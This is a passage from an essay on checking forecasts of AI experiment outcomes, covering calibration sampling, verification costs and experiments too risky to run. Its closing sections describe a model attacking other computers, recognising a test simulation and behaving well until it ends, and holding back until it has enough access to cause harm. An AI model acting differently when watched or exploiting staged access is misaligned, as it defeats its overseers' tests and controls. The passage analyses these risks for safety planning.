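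The company can check the forecaster by storing each forecast before any result exists, then running a random sample of the experiments it would otherwise have skipped. If 90 of 100 changes with a forecast of 0.9 turn out to help, the forecaster passes. But the true rate could still be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent, so the value of perfect information could be between about 1.1 and 3.5, and the company still wouldn't know whether to pay 3 for a run.

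High-stakes decisions need far more checking. If a bad change would do 20 times as much harm as a run costs, skipping the run requires a forecast above 0.95. To be 95 percent confident that changes with such forecasts help at least 95 percent of the time, the company would need 59 test runs in a row without a failure. If the harm is 200 times the cost, the threshold rises to 0.995 and the company would need 598 runs without a failure. At 100 GPU-hours each and $2.50 per GPU-hour, those 598 runs would cost about $150,000. That may be reasonable for a company that makes thousands of similar decisions, but for a dozen decisions it is cheaper to run the experiments.

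A forecaster can also pass the overall test while being unreliable on one kind of experiment. Suppose 90 percent of the skipped experiments are routine changes, which help 95 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent involve a new kind of training, which helps 45 percent of the time. The overall rate is 90 percent, so a forecaster that always answers 0.9 looks perfectly calibrated. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten experiments of the new kind. The company should therefore sample those separately and keep running them until it has enough results to judge the forecaster on them alone.

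Some results may stay hard to forecast however many records a lab collects. Ko and colleagues found that the pattern of mistakes made by MLE-World, their model for predicting what programs do, depended on what a program's text can reveal rather than how often each outcome appeared in training. The lab could list the outcomes that are hard to predict from the text and always test for them.

No check on past experiments covers a new kind of model, because a random sample of old experiments doesn't contain it. The forecaster may also be less capable than the model it has to forecast. Dorner and colleagues show how this can produce a wrong ranking when an older model grades newer ones. Suppose the grader knows the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The grader gives A a score of 90 and B, the better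 model, a score of 85, because it marks a correct answer as a mistake whenever its own answer is wrong.

A good forecasting record is some evidence that a forecast about a new model will be right, because new models usually resemble old ones in most respects. It is reasonable evidence when the forecast is about the loss of a slightly larger model trained in the same way. It is much weaker when the new model has an ability that no earlier model had, because the records contain no example of how a model uses that ability.

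### Experiments that nobody should run

For some questions about AI, the obvious experiment would be reckless. For example, a lab could test whether a model that can break into computer networks would do so unprompted by giving it an open internet connection and waiting. The decision rule covers such experiments if the lab counts the harm they might do as a loss. If the information is worth 9 and the experiment has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 100, so nobody should run it. But the 1 percent is itself a forecast, and the lab can't check it by running the experiment.

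The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from forecasts, smaller models, and simulations on closed machines. The argument for relying on it is that a lab can't put off deciding whether to give the model internet access, and if it refuses to use a forecast, it will be acting on somebody's unstated guess. Other fields also make decisions using indirect evidence. Jackson and colleagues work on estimates of how many people in the United Kingdom have HIV, which nobody can measure directly. Their statistical model combines surveys, registers and expert opinion, and a value-of-information calculation shows which further data would make the estimate more precise. A lab could use the same calculation to choose between a test on a smaller model and a more realistic simulation.

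The argument against testing a stand-in is that nobody can check how it relates to the real thing. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance that the model would attack other computers if it had internet access. The lab tests a smaller model in a simulation and sees no attack. If the test would expose 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 2 percent of safe ones, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. If it would expose only 30 percent of dangerous models, the probability falls only to about 0.7 percent. To find out which detection rate is right, the lab would have to compare the test's results with the behavior of many dangerous models that really had internet access.

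The lower figure is a concern because the smaller model may lack the skill to attack anything, and the larger one may recognize the simulation and behave well until it is over. Prediction-powered inference can't help because it needs real runs to correct the forecasts, and there are none.

How much evidence the lab needs also depends on the decision. If internet access would bring a benefit of 10 and an attack would do harm of 10,000, the lab should grant access only if the probability of good behavior is above 0.999. Verifying forecasts at that level would take about 3,000 comparable cases without a failure, and the lab has none. A forecast of danger needs much less evidence, because if the lab acts on it wrongly, it loses only the benefit of 10. So the lab can reasonably stop a dangerous step because of a forecast alone, but it needs other evidence too before approving one. Critics of this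 policy can reply that refusing sometimes does serious harm. For example, a lab that holds back a model able to find security flaws may leave hospitals and power companies exposed to attackers who have a similar one.

A lab can reduce how far it has to extrapolate by expanding the model's access in stages. It could give the model access to one website, then ten, then a thousand, writing down a forecast before each stage and keeping people able to cut the connection. Each stage adds a real result close to the dangerous case, and a badly wrong forecast is a reason to stop. This works only if harmful behavior increases gradually with access. A model that behaves well until it has enough access to succeed in causing harm would match the forecast at every stage but the last.
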